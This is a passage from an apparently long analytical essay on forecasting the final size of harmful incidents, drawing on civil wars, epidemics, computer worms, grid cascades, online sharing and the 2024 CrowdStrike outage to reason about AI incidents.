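In *Beyond Zeroes and Ones* (2017), Stephen Chaudoin, Zachary Peskowitz and Christopher Stanton reached the more reassuring conclusion that, although civil conflicts tend to persist, past fighting rarely makes them more severe. A conflict's intensity tends to return to its average, at a speed that varies between conflicts.

Whether fighting returns to its usual level makes a large difference to a war's final size. Suppose a war usually causes 1,000 deaths a year but causes 10,000 in one year. If the level then moves halfway back each year (on a logarithmic scale), the next three years will cause about 3,160, 1,780 and 1,330 deaths, for a four-year total of about 16,300. If fighting stays at the new level, the total will be 40,000.

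The simulation by Clauset and colleagues includes only a weak version of this effect. Large simulated civil wars tend to subside, but each war doesn't have its own average. The simulation therefore gives the same forecast for a war that has just jumped from 1,000 deaths a year to 10,000 as for one that has caused 10,000 every year for a decade. If Chaudoin and colleagues are right, the second war is more likely to stay at that level, and a forecaster who knows the history of both wars can give narrower ranges than the simulation does.

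The VIEWS scores offer some support for this. The past-12-months baseline did better than the latest-month baseline in all six years, as we would expect if unusual months tend not to last. But part of its advantage comes from predicting a wider range of outcomes, because the latest-month baseline includes only small random changes.

A war that tends to return to its average can still escalate to an extreme. The tendency makes a jump less likely to last, but even a short jump can account for most of a war's deaths. It is also less useful for forecasting early on, because a war that has lasted only a year has no established average. The same would be true of an AI incident in its first hours, unless similar past incidents gave some idea of a normal level.

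### What a forecaster could know about a particular war

Knowing whether a war is about to end often helps a forecast most. For example, suppose a war has caused 20,000 deaths so far and now causes 1,000 a year. If it will almost certainly end after one more year, the fivefold range calculated above gives a final size between about 20,200 and 25,000. If it continues for ten years at the current level, the total will be 30,000. If fighting instead rises tenfold immediately and stays there for the ten years, the total will be 120,000.

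The stopping rate of 9% is an average across wars that had already lasted more than four years. Some of those wars were close to a settlement and others were not, so news of serious negotiations could considerably change the estimate for a particular war. VIEWS forecasts already take some of this into account. PRIO says its forecast of 7,700 deaths in Israel and Palestine in 2026, down from about 14,000 in the first ten months of 2025, partly reflects the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025.

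The type of dispute could help predict escalation in an ongoing war. Clauset and colleagues suggest, for example, that a separatist conflict may carry a higher risk of escalation than a military coup. They also mention feedback between the fighting and domestic politics, which would be harder to include in a forecast because the war changes the conditions the forecast depends on.

Much of this information is hard to get in time. Mittermaier and colleagues write that detailed data on political and economic conditions are often missing or out of date, and that structural causes such as poverty change too slowly to show when violence will break out. Models therefore rely mostly on the history of the fighting. Mittermaier and colleagues also note that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data, for example on the motives of key actors. Better information could reduce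 that part of the uncertainty, but nobody yet knows how large it is.

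## What makes a final size predictable in theory

Even a forecaster who understood the process perfectly would still be somewhat uncertain about the final size. Penn, Pakkanen and colleagues (2022) separate the randomness of an outbreak itself from imperfect knowledge of its parameters in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*. The two are hard to tell apart in real data because each epidemic happens only once. In a model with known rules, a forecaster can calculate the randomness exactly. The calculations below use invented numbers and change one feature of the process at a time.

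### Repeated multiplication

Suppose an incident's escalation factor each hour is 1/2, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. To see how far the hourly harm could move in eight hours, count each doubling as +1 and each halving as −1. One step then has an average of 0 and a variance of:

¼ × 1² + ½ × 0² + ¼ × (−1)² = ½

The variances of independent steps add up, so eight steps have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 doublings. Two standard deviations are four doublings, a factor of 16. Going that far each way gives a 256-fold range, from a sixteenth of the current hourly harm to 16 times as much. About 98% of outcomes fall within that range, by exact count.

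The table shows how the same range changes with the number of steps left and the size of the factors.

| Steps left | Factors of 1/2, 1 or 2 | Factors of 0.8, 1 or 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 8 | 256-fold | 6-fold |
| 32 | 65,536-fold | 36-fold |

The length of a step does not affect the range of possible final sizes. Eight one-year steps in a war and eight one-minute steps in a chain of AI agents give the same range if the factors are the same. An incident that lasts an afternoon can therefore be as unpredictable as a long war if it goes through as many steps.

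Here, a step is the time one factor holds before a new, independent one replaces it. If each factor held for two hours, eight hours would contain only four factors, each applied twice, and the range would grow to about 2,500-fold. If halvings tended to follow doublings, the range would shrink, as it does for wars that return to their usual level.

After many steps, the harm per step is approximately log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (2024) shows that the approximation fails after only a few steps, and that factors with a power-law tail produce even more extreme sizes. The factors measured in civil wars have such a tail.

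The average outcome also rises above the typical one. After eight steps, the median hourly harm is unchanged, but the average is 2.57 times its starting value. About 4% of incidents grow at least 16-fold, and these account for a third of the average. According to Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, averages from a simulation of this kind fluctuate greatly until it has run often enough to include the rare cases. An average of a few dozen past incidents would have the same problem.

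The range for the final size is narrower than the range for the hourly harm, because harm that has already happened stays in the total. Suppose an incident is now causing 100 harms an hour. The next eight hours will add about 100 harms if the hourly harm halves each hour, and about 51,000 if it doubles each hour. The larger total is about 256 times the smaller if the incident has already caused 100 harms, but only about six times the smaller if it has already caused 10,000.

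### Stopping

Most incidents don't last for a fixed number of steps. Suppose an incident causes 1,000 harms in its first hour, and then either stops, with probability s, or continues with a new factor. With the factors above, the average factor is:

m = ¼ × ½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.125

The second hour happens with probability 1 − s, so it adds 1,000 × (1 − s)m harms on average. Each later hour multiplies this by (1 − s)m again. The expected total, which is the average over many such incidents, is the sum of these terms:

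1,000 × [1 + (1 − s)m + ((1 − s)m)² + …] = 1,000 ÷ [1 − (1 − s)m]

The sum is finite only if (1 − s)m is less than 1.

| Stopping rate per hour | Average length | Expected total if harm stays level | Expected total with the changing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 2,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.2 | 5 hours | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 10,000 | no finite value |

Escalation adds only about 14% to the expected total at a stopping rate of 0.5, but doubles it at 0.2. At 0.1, each hour adds 1.25% more to the expected total than the hour before, so the total grows without limit. Each incident still ends, but a few very long ones dominate the average. The first 100 hours alone contribute about 197,000 harms to the expected total, and later hours add more, although only one incident in 38,000 lasts beyond 100 hours.

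A finite average doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. At a stopping rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is about 3,300 harms, which is more than the average. The standard deviation is finite only when the stopping rate is above 0.36. At 0.2, for example, it is infinite, although the expected total is 10,000.

Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, prove that growth of this kind with a constant stopping rate produces a power law. If f is the factor and E means the average, then the exponent a solves:

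(1 − s) × E[fᵃ] = 1

The probability that an incident exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −a, where a is one less than the exponent used earlier for Richardson's law. The value of a is about 2.5 at a stopping rate of 0.5, 1.4 at 0.2 and 0.94 at 0.1. The average size is finite only if a is above 1. Among incidents that have passed some very large size, about 0.5% also pass eight times that size at a stopping rate of 0.5, compared with about 6% at 0.2 and 14% at 0.1.

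The first result assumes that the factors are independent, and Beare and Toda show how much this assumption can matter. They fitted a growth model to the populations of Japanese municipalities from 1970 to 2010. The actual sizes have an exponent of about 1.3, which means that about one in 20 of the municipalities above a given large size are also above ten times that size. With independent growth rates, the model gave an exponent of 8 or 9, which would make that share at most one in 100 million. When they let municipalities stay in phases of faster or slower growth, the model's exponent came close to 1.3. If some AI incidents have a lasting tendency to escalate, a forecaster who assumes independent factors could likewise greatly underestimate the chance of very large incidents.

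In practice, no total can be infinite, because there are only so many people or systems to harm. But past averages are still a poor guide here, as with other heavy tails. *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021), which studies repeated multiplication with occasional resets, also describes the variance as highly volatile.

### Branching

Harm can also spread from one case to the next, for example when an AI agent passes a wrong figure to others that rely on it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes directly. A single case leads on average to R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

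1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

One case leads on average to 10 cases in all if the reproduction number (R) is 0.9, and to 100 if R is 0.99. A 10% error in estimating R can therefore change the forecast tenfold.

Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, derive the full distribution for the case where the number of direct new cases follows a Poisson distribution, which describes many small, independent chances of passing something on. The probability of exactly k cases in all is then:

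P(k) = e^(−Rk) × (Rk)^(k−1) ÷ k!

The variance of the total, V, has two sources. The first case causes a random number of new cases, and each of those starts a chain whose total is also random. This gives V = R × V + R ÷ (1 − R)², so V = R ÷ (1 − R)³.

| Reproduction number | Average total | Standard deviation | Median total | Ends with the first case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
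| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 2 | 37% |

More than half of all outbreaks end with one or two cases whether R, the average number of new cases each case causes, is 0.9 or 0.99. The two values differ almost entirely in the rare large outbreaks, so a handful of small ones tells a forecaster little about how bad the next could be. Even 100 cases traced to their source would leave a standard error of about 0.09 in the estimate of R. An estimate of 0.9 would then be compatible with values from about 0.7, where one case leads to three or four in all on average, to 1.1, where the expected total has no limit.

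At a reproduction number of 0.99, the sizes look like a power law with an exponent of 3/2 over the range that *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019) examines. Clauset's exponent for large interstate wars is almost the same, at 1.53. Repeated multiplication with random stopping can also produce a power law with that exponent, so the match doesn't show that wars spread by branching.

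Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, calculated how precise a forecast could be if the forecaster knew the reproduction number, R, exactly. In his model, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the average unless R is below about 0.41, which means that infected people recover or go into isolation at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others. This limit is lower than the 0.5 in the Poisson version above because Drake also lets how long people are infectious vary at random.

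Uneven spread makes forecasts worse. Suppose nine cases in ten cause no others and the tenth causes nine, as might happen if many agents read the same faulty file. The reproduction number is still 0.9 and the average total 10, but the standard deviation of the total rises from 30 to 85. Penn and colleagues point out that outbreak sizes can vary enormously even without such superspreading.

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) used 8 billion simulated cascades on a network modelled on Twitter to measure how well a forecaster could predict a cascade's size from its reproduction number, R, and the user who started it. When every item had the same R, between 0.2 and 0.3, a forecaster who knew both could explain about 93% of the variance in size. When R averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% between items, the share fell to 60% even though the forecaster knew each item's exact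 R, probably because items with a higher R had larger and less predictable cascades. In a separate test with R at 0.3, the share fell from 80% to below 60% when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of R rose from 20% to 30%.

These forecasts all start from a single case or user. If 100 unrelated cases are already active and the reproduction number R is 0.9, the expected total is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, so chance matters much less. If R is 0.99, the expected total is 10,000 and the standard deviation is still almost as large. *On some compound distributions with Borel summands* (2014) applies the same mathematics to insurance claims that trigger further claims. An insurer could forecast the cost of 100 unrelated errors much more accurately than the cost of one, as long as R is not too close to 1.

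### A closed population

When the reproduction number is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it runs out of people to infect. Even then, it may die out early by chance. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one case dies out. For this to happen, the chain started by each direct new case must also die out. With Poisson numbers of new cases, that gives:

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At a reproduction number of 1.5, q is about 0.42.

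A similar equation gives the final size if the outbreak takes off. Suppose it reaches a share z of the population, and each infected person makes R infectious contacts at random. Each member of the population then receives Rz such contacts on average and escapes all of them with probability e^(−Rz). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, so:

1 − z = e^(−Rz)

At a reproduction number of 1.5, z is about 0.58. Britton and Pardoux calculate that an outbreak that takes off among 1,000 people has about a 95% chance of infecting 583 of them, plus or minus 80. The upper end of that range is only 1.3 times the lower end. In a population of a million, the same formula gives about 583,000, with a margin of less than 3,000 either way. A simulation study of staff outbreaks, *Infectious Disease in the Workplace*, likewise found that the relative spread shrinks as the workforce grows.

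Before the outbreak takes off, a single forecast range hides what is likely to happen. A 90% range for the 1,000 people would have to run from a few cases to more than 600, although a total of 200 or 300 is very unlikely. A more informative forecast would give a 42% chance of almost no spread and a 58% chance of about 583 cases. The chance of almost no spread depends on details that barely affect the size of an outbreak that takes off. Britton and Pardoux find that if the infectious period varies at random instead of being fixed, the outbreak has a 67% chance of dying out, but one that takes off still reaches 58% of people.

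A ceiling also reduces the damage done by a poor estimate of R.

| Reproduction number | Dies out early | Share reached if it takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 91% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |

In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a true reproduction number of 3 and added noise to the daily counts. Even with data up to the peak, their estimates of R ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. In the equation above, those two values correspond to final sizes of 76% and 99% of the population, which differ by a factor of only 1.3 although the estimates of R differ by a factor of 2.7. Forecasting the final size this closely requires knowing the population size and the share of cases that get counted, and Melikechi and colleagues assume both are known. If the true population were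 twice as large as the forecaster believed, the forecast total would be half the true total.

Good estimates also tend to come late. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that the early growth rate and the height and timing of the peak become much clearer by the time the outbreak peaks. But an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.5 peaks when a third of the population has caught the disease, which is 57% of the final total.

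AI developers may have an advantage here, because they often know how many people use a product. If a fault can affect each of 10,000 users once and has already affected 500, the final size must be between 500 and 10,000, whatever the escalation factors are. This ceiling applies to the number of users affected, but not to the number of harmful outputs if the same user can receive them repeatedly.

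### A response that grows with the incident

People respond more strongly to large incidents than to small ones. Take again the incident with a stopping rate of 0.1, whose expected total had no finite value. Suppose the developer withdraws the system at the end of any hour with at least 8,000 harms, eight times as many as in the first hour. Let V(k) be the expected total, in thousands, from an hour that is k doublings above the first. Then V(3) = 8, because the incident ends there, and below that level:

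V(k) = 2ᵏ + 0.9 × [¼V(k − 1) + ½V(k) + ¼V(k + 1)]

The solution gives an expected total of about 10,800 harms from the first hour. Only 14% of incidents reach 8,000 harms in an hour, so the rule doesn't affect the other 86%. The response lowers the upper end of the forecast range but not the lower end. The tendency of large civil wars to subside has a similar effect in the simulation by Clauset and colleagues.

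A slower or later response helps less. If the withdrawal takes effect three hours later, the expected total rises from 10,800 to about 14,300. If the developer doesn't act until harms reach 32,000 an hour, the expected total is about 18,000.

Drake studied how delayed intervention affects outbreaks whose reproduction number starts at 2 or about 1.1 and falls to 0.5 once health authorities step in. The average final size grew roughly exponentially with the delay. The standard deviation was always larger than the average, and it grew faster with delay. Acting early therefore makes an outbreak smaller and its final size easier to forecast.

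The response can also come from the public rather than an authority. According to *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025), the peak can be lower when people reduce their contacts as infections rise, so a forecast that ignores this feedback can be wrong. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about final size, using a model in which people gradually give up burials that spread the disease.

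The strength of a response is much harder to predict. According to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), the numbers that describe behaviour are difficult to estimate early in an outbreak, before people have had much to react to. The paper also cites a review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68% fitted their model to real data, but only 25% compared its forecasts with real data. A response can also fade as cases fall, which allows a new wave. Similarly, an AI incident could start growing again if a developer restores a withdrawn feature too soon.

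### What to measure in AI incidents

To find out which of these calculations applies to AI incidents, researchers would need records of how each incident developed, as well as its final size.

| Quantity | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Escalation factors, and whether high ones tend to follow one another | Harm in each period, with periods short enough to show when the rate changes |
| Stopping rate, by age and size of the incident | Start and end times, including those of small incidents |
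| Reproduction number, and how unevenly cases spread | Which case caused which |
| Ceiling | Number of people or systems exposed, and whether the same one can be harmed twice |
| Response | The level of harm that led someone to act, and the time until the action took effect |

A forecaster first needs to know whether cases cause further cases. An incident in which a chatbot gives every customer the same wrong date has a reproduction number of zero. Its final size depends on how many people use the chatbot, how often it makes the error and how long it stays online, and the developer may be able to estimate all three within hours.

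Some of these quantities take far more data to estimate than others. Researchers could tell a stopping rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2 by following about 30 incidents from start to finish, but they would need nearly 1,900 cases traced to their source to tell a reproduction number of 0.9 from one of 0.99. At a reproduction number of 0.9, an outbreak averages only 10 cases, so researchers would have to combine many incidents and assume that they all spread in the same way.

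Missing small incidents would bias the expected total upward. Suppose the true stopping rate is 0.5 an hour, but nobody reports the half of incidents that end within the first hour. The remaining incidents last three hours on average instead of two, so the estimated stopping rate would be 0.33 an hour. With the escalation factors used above, the expected total for an incident that starts with 1,000 harms would then appear to be 4,000 instead of about 2,300.

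## What epidemics, computer worms, blackouts and software failures show

Epidemiologists, security researchers and grid engineers have much of the detailed data that is missing for AI incidents. They have used it to test how early they can predict how far an outbreak or failure will spread. The results vary widely, mostly because outbreaks and failures differ in how they spread and who can stop them.

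### Epidemics

In spring 2020, Spain published daily counts of COVID-19 cases for weeks before the first wave peaked. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that such counts cannot show in advance when an epidemic will peak and end.

One study adds lockdown to a standard epidemic model. People who could catch the disease enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. Infections eventually fall only if the reproduction number before lockdown, multiplied by the share of people who stay outside confinement, is below 1.

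Castro and colleagues fitted this model to official figures up to March 29, about two weeks after the lockdown began. They found a 26% chance that the measures then in force would make cases peak and a 74% chance that the measures would only slow the growth. Cases peaked around April 18.

That outcome doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. On March 30 Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, so nobody can know whether cases would have peaked under the earlier rules.

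The forecast was so uncertain because a lockdown that works and one that fails can look almost the same at first. The table applies the formula from *Predictability* to two lockdowns. The first uses the rates from one of the paper's tests, and the second changes only the rate at which people leave confinement.

| People leaving confinement per day | Long-run share outside | Active cases after 18 days | Active cases after 100 days |
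|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 10% | 76 times the start | 2,300 times, still rising |
| 0.3% | 5% | 72 times the start | 440 times, falling |

After 18 days the two epidemics differ by only 6%, a difference that ordinary errors in the case counts could easily hide. Growth has slowed noticeably in both, so a slowdown alone is weak evidence that an outbreak is under control.

Better data would help only partly. Castro and colleagues also fitted their model to invented, error-free data from an epidemic that the lockdown does not control. The fitted model put the chance that the lockdown would succeed at 3%, which is close to the right answer, so "No, they can't" is a little too strong. But the range of possible case numbers was still very wide, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow it.

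The end was also hard to forecast. Three weeks after the peak, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

Other researchers do forecast turning points early. The method in *Tracking and forecasting milepost moments of the epidemic in the early-outbreak* assumes that the intervention is effective, but in Spain in late March nobody knew whether it was.

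Forecasts of an outbreak's total cases can be much better once it has passed its turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a growth curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in the Toronto area, which came in two waves. With data up to May 25, a day after new cases in the second wave began to slow, the estimated maximum was 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. By early June it settled at about 249, so the two earlier estimates were each off by about 10%.

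However, these estimates came late, and the turning points were hard to detect. The upturn that started the second wave on April 27 became detectable only on about May 2. A forecast based on a curve fitted to the first wave would have left out every case in the second.

The response also sped up during the 2003 SARS outbreak. Drake notes that patients at first went into isolation about six days after their symptoms began, but by the fourth week the delay was only about two days. A forecast based on the first week would have greatly overestimated how long later patients could infect others.

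### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected at least 359,000 computers. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within about ten minutes.

Both worms chose their targets at random, which gives a forecaster a way to estimate the ceiling on their spread. An infected computer sends η probes a minute to random internet addresses, of which there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion. If N computers are vulnerable, each probe has a chance of N ÷ 2³² of reaching one. Early on, each infected computer therefore infects α = ηN ÷ 2³² others a minute. Rearranging gives:

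N = 2³² × α ÷ η

For Code Red, a growth rate (α) of 3% a minute and a probe rate of 358 a minute give about 360,000 vulnerable computers. This example only illustrates the formula, because the probe rate was calculated from the known number of infections.

An error in the growth rate affects this forecast far less than an error in a reproduction number close to 1. If the estimate of α is 20% too high, the estimate of N is also 20% too high.

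*Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) tested the method on 100 simulated outbreaks of Code Red, with monitors watching about one address in 4,000. The estimated growth rate became stable by the time the worm had infected 1% to 2% of vulnerable computers, or 3,600 to 7,200 machines. That estimate was still very rough, and the estimate of the total number of vulnerable computers was rougher.

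*The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) used an improved method that gave a stable estimate of a worm's growth rate when only 0.3% of its targets were infected. In the run the paper describes in detail, that was 157 minutes after the start, about four hours before the worm reached 80% of its targets.

Chance affected the timing of the simulated worm outbreaks more than their size. In the 2003 tests, the time to infect 2% of vulnerable computers varied from 200 to 258 minutes, although every outbreak had the same maximum size. Drake mentions the opposite pattern in West Africa, where the timing of yearly meningitis outbreaks was highly predictable but their final size varied greatly.

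The worm results come from simulations that largely follow the model behind the forecast, so they show what forecasting can achieve under good conditions. Real worms spread less regularly. In the simulation, Slammer infected most vulnerable computers within three minutes, but the real worm took about ten because its own traffic clogged the network. A forecast would have overestimated its speed by a factor of about three but correctly predicted that it would reach nearly every vulnerable computer.

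Slammer's ceiling would also have been harder to estimate. The formula for N depends on η, the average number of probes each infected computer sent. That average is difficult to measure because the number of probes depended on each computer's internet connection and varied by several orders of magnitude.

Even the number of computers already infected can be hard to know. A monitor detects an infected computer only when one of that computer's random probes reaches a monitored address. In one simulated set-up, this would take about 90 minutes on average. While the worm was growing by 3% a minute, the monitors would have detected only about a quarter of the infected computers. Zou and colleagues derived a correction for the undetected computers. The result is a nowcast, an estimate of how much has already happened.

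The correction assumes that a worm picks its targets at random. The Blaster worm worked through addresses in order, so a monitor could go days without receiving a probe. In a simulation of a similar worm, monitors on 16 blocks of addresses detected fewer than 0.1% of infected computers. Spreading the same number of monitored addresses over 1,024 blocks raised that to almost 4%. This is why researchers never got a reliable count of how many computers Blaster infected.

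### Power grids

When a power line fails, others may fail after it, and a long chain of failures can cause a blackout. American grid operators have to report the time of each failure, so researchers can see how these chains develop.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, studied 8,864 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They grouped outages into a cascade if each began within an hour of the one before. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new stage. This gave 5,227 cascades, most of which ended after the first stage.

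The reproduction number rose as cascades went on. The 6,254 outages in the first stage led to 1,143 in the second, or 0.18 per outage. The next three values were 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and later ones varied around 0.75.

A forecaster who used a single average would predict typical cascades well but underestimate long ones. Across all stages, each outage led to an average of 0.29 outages in the next stage, which implies a total of 1.41 for each initial outage. The separate values for each stage, which rise as a cascade continues, imply almost the same total, 1.38. But for each outage in the fifth stage, they imply a total of 4 from then on, including that outage, while the average still implies 1.41. By then the cascade is dangerous, and a forecast based on the average would be too low by almost a factor of three.

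With the rising values, Dobson and Carreras closely reproduced how often cascades of different sizes occurred. They estimated the values and checked the result on the same ten years of data, so they did not test the model on new cascades. The model gives only probabilities for the final size and can't identify which lines will fail.

*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) used a longer record, with 10,942 outages and 6,687 cascades over 14 years. It found that the probability that a cascade has exactly k stages is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ k³. A cascade therefore has about a 17% chance of continuing after its first stage, 52% after its third and 82% after its tenth. Like civil wars, cascades become less likely to stop the longer they have been going.

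This has two possible explanations. Each failure may weaken the grid and make the next one more likely. Or some cascades may be more likely to continue from the start, for example because of a storm, and these make up a growing share of those still going. Such a mixture can produce the same pattern even if each cascade's chance of continuing stays constant. Suppose 95% of cascades have a 13% chance of continuing after each stage and the other 5% have a 75% chance. The overall chance of continuing would then be 16% after the first stage, 27% after the second, 52% after the third and 69% after the fourth.

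If storms explain why a cascade becomes more likely to continue with each stage, a forecaster can check the weather to recognise a dangerous cascade as soon as it starts. Dobson found that 3.7% of cascades during storms reached ten or more stages, compared with 0.4% at other times. But the chance of continuing also rose with each stage when there was no storm, so storms explain only part of the pattern.

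Some apparent cascades may also be coincidences. The method groups outages by timing and ignores their causes, so if lightning separately knocks out two lines within an hour, the two outages count as one cascade. Dobson and Carreras found that doubling the time limits barely changed their results, but that test can't distinguish storm damage from failures that cause one another.

Estimating how often large cascades happen also takes many examples. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the probability of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. He says collecting that many takes 1.3 years, but he seems to have used the yearly number of outages rather than cascades. At 6,687 cascades in 14 years, it would take about 2.1 years. The AI Incident Database adds only a few hundred incidents a year, of many different kinds, so collecting 1,000 similar AI incidents could take much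 longer.

### Online sharing

Social networks record each step as a photo spreads from user to user. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed 150,572 public photos posted on Facebook in June 2013, each for 28 days and each with at least five reshares. Half of the photos had about 10 reshares or fewer, but the average was 61, so the distribution had a heavy tail.

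Cheng and colleagues call it "pathological" to predict a photo's final number of reshares directly from the start of its spread. Almost all photos get few reshares, so a model that always predicts a small number will usually be right but not useful. They instead asked whether a photo with a given number of reshares would reach twice that number. About half do, so guessing would be right half the time.

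Once a photo had five reshares, their model correctly predicted whether it would reach ten 79.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.6% when the model only had to distinguish the most-shared quarter of photos from the least-shared quarter. Predictions also improved as a photo spread, so it was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

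Speed was the best predictor. The model was right 78% of the time using only timing, such as how quickly the first reshares came, compared with 56% using only the photo and its caption. If the same were true of AI incidents, a developer could learn a lot from the times of the first reports, even before anyone understood the fault.

A correct prediction of one doubling still leaves the final size very uncertain. If photo sizes follow the power law that Cheng and colleagues describe, 90% of the photos that reach ten reshares end up with about 11 to 200. Further growth was hardest to predict among the most reshared photos. The early spread showed much less about it among photos that eventually had 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than among those with 100 to 200.

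For some decisions, though, such as whether to roll back a faulty model, a yes-or-no forecast can be enough.

The results may not carry over easily to incidents that someone tries to stop. Cheng and colleagues left out photos that were deleted during the 28 days, so they trained their model only on cascades that deletion did not cut short. They also tested it on photos from the same month as the training photos, which is easier than predicting a later month, when the network or its users may have changed.

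### A faulty software update

On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a faulty update that made them crash, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company reversed the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In an alert that day, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike reported that computers that came online after 05:27 were not affected.

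TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong* reports that CrowdStrike's update affected about 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. The crashes did not spread from one computer to another, so the reproduction number was zero. After CrowdStrike reversed the update, it could not reach any more computers.

The same number would have been much harder to forecast at 04:30. CrowdStrike could have estimated how many computers with the affected version were online, but the final count also depended on how soon its engineers would find the fault. The company's own response was the main uncertainty until it acted.

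Reversing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, so the harm continued. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems were working again within hours and that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by the evening of July 29, ten days after the update.

The number of computers the faulty update reached was a poor guide to the total loss. If the 8.5 million computers had been out of use for an average of one day, the loss would have been 204 million computer-hours. If the average had been three days, it would have been 612 million, with the same computers affected.

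CrowdStrike contained the incident, meaning it stopped the spread, long before its customers finished repairing the damage. The same may be true of an AI developer who withdraws a faulty model, because people may already have acted on its wrong answers. Forecasters could then estimate the number of people reached accurately within hours, but their estimates of the money lost would still span a wide range.

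### Borrowing a distribution from another field

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes a way to forecast when AI data are scarce. The forecaster starts with the distribution of outcomes in a similar process that doesn't involve AI and has more data, then adjusts it. Perrier calls the result a lookalike distribution.

One version of the method adds a small chance of an extreme failure. If F(x) is the probability that an outcome in the borrowed distribution is x or less, and H(x) is the same probability for a distribution with a heavy tail, the adjusted version is:

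(1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × H(x)

Here ε is the probability of an extreme failure. In another version, the forecaster starts with the borrowed distribution unchanged, updates it as AI data arrive, and replaces it with a heavier-tailed one if it no longer fits.

Perrier uses an invented delivery business as an example. In the warehouse, human workers take 10 units of time on average to pick an order. He assumes that AI-controlled robots would need 8 but would have a 2% chance of a failure with a heavy tail. He makes similar assumptions about forecasting demand and delivering orders.

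No AI data yet confirm the adjustment, which is its main weakness. Perrier chose the 2% and the shape of the tail as illustrations, and suggests that experts could set them by judgement until there are enough data. Those choices largely determine the forecast of very large incidents. Suppose a forecaster gives AI incidents a 2% chance of coming from a power-law tail that starts at 1,000 people harmed. If the probability of exceeding a given size in the tail is inversely proportional to that size, 1 incident in 5,000 will come from the tail and harm more than 100,000 people. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the size, only 1 in 500,000 will.

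Checking the tail would take a long time, because even 1,000 comparable incidents would include only about 20 from the added tail. If the true figure were 1 in 5,000, an estimate based on those 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 38,000.

Perrier's results also depend on the statistical method he uses to connect the three stages of the business. He compares a version without AI to one that uses AI throughout. With one method, AI lowers the average total from about 13 to 12 but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. With the other, AI raises the average total too, from about 40 to 44. AI makes the worst outcomes worse under both methods, but Perrier built that risk into his assumptions.

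A forecaster can also easily choose a tail that doesn't do what they intend. For the AI system that predicts demand, Perrier assumes that ordinary errors are typically about 8 percentage points in either direction. The distribution he adds for extreme errors has an average of only 3.7, so most of the supposedly extreme errors would be smaller than the ordinary ones. Real data would quickly expose a mistake like this, but a forecaster without data might not notice it.

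Distributions borrowed from other kinds of failure can still show how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. A forecaster could run the forecast once with a distribution from software failures and once with a distribution from power cuts. If both results support the same decision, the choice of distribution matters less.

### What went with good forecasts

The better forecasts of total spread mostly came from cases where the spread had an upper limit and was likely to reach it. The Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable computer, so a good estimate of their number would also have been a good forecast of its final size. Spain's population was a well-known upper limit for COVID-19 there, but it helped much less because the outcome depended on whether the lockdown would stop the epidemic long before it reached everyone.

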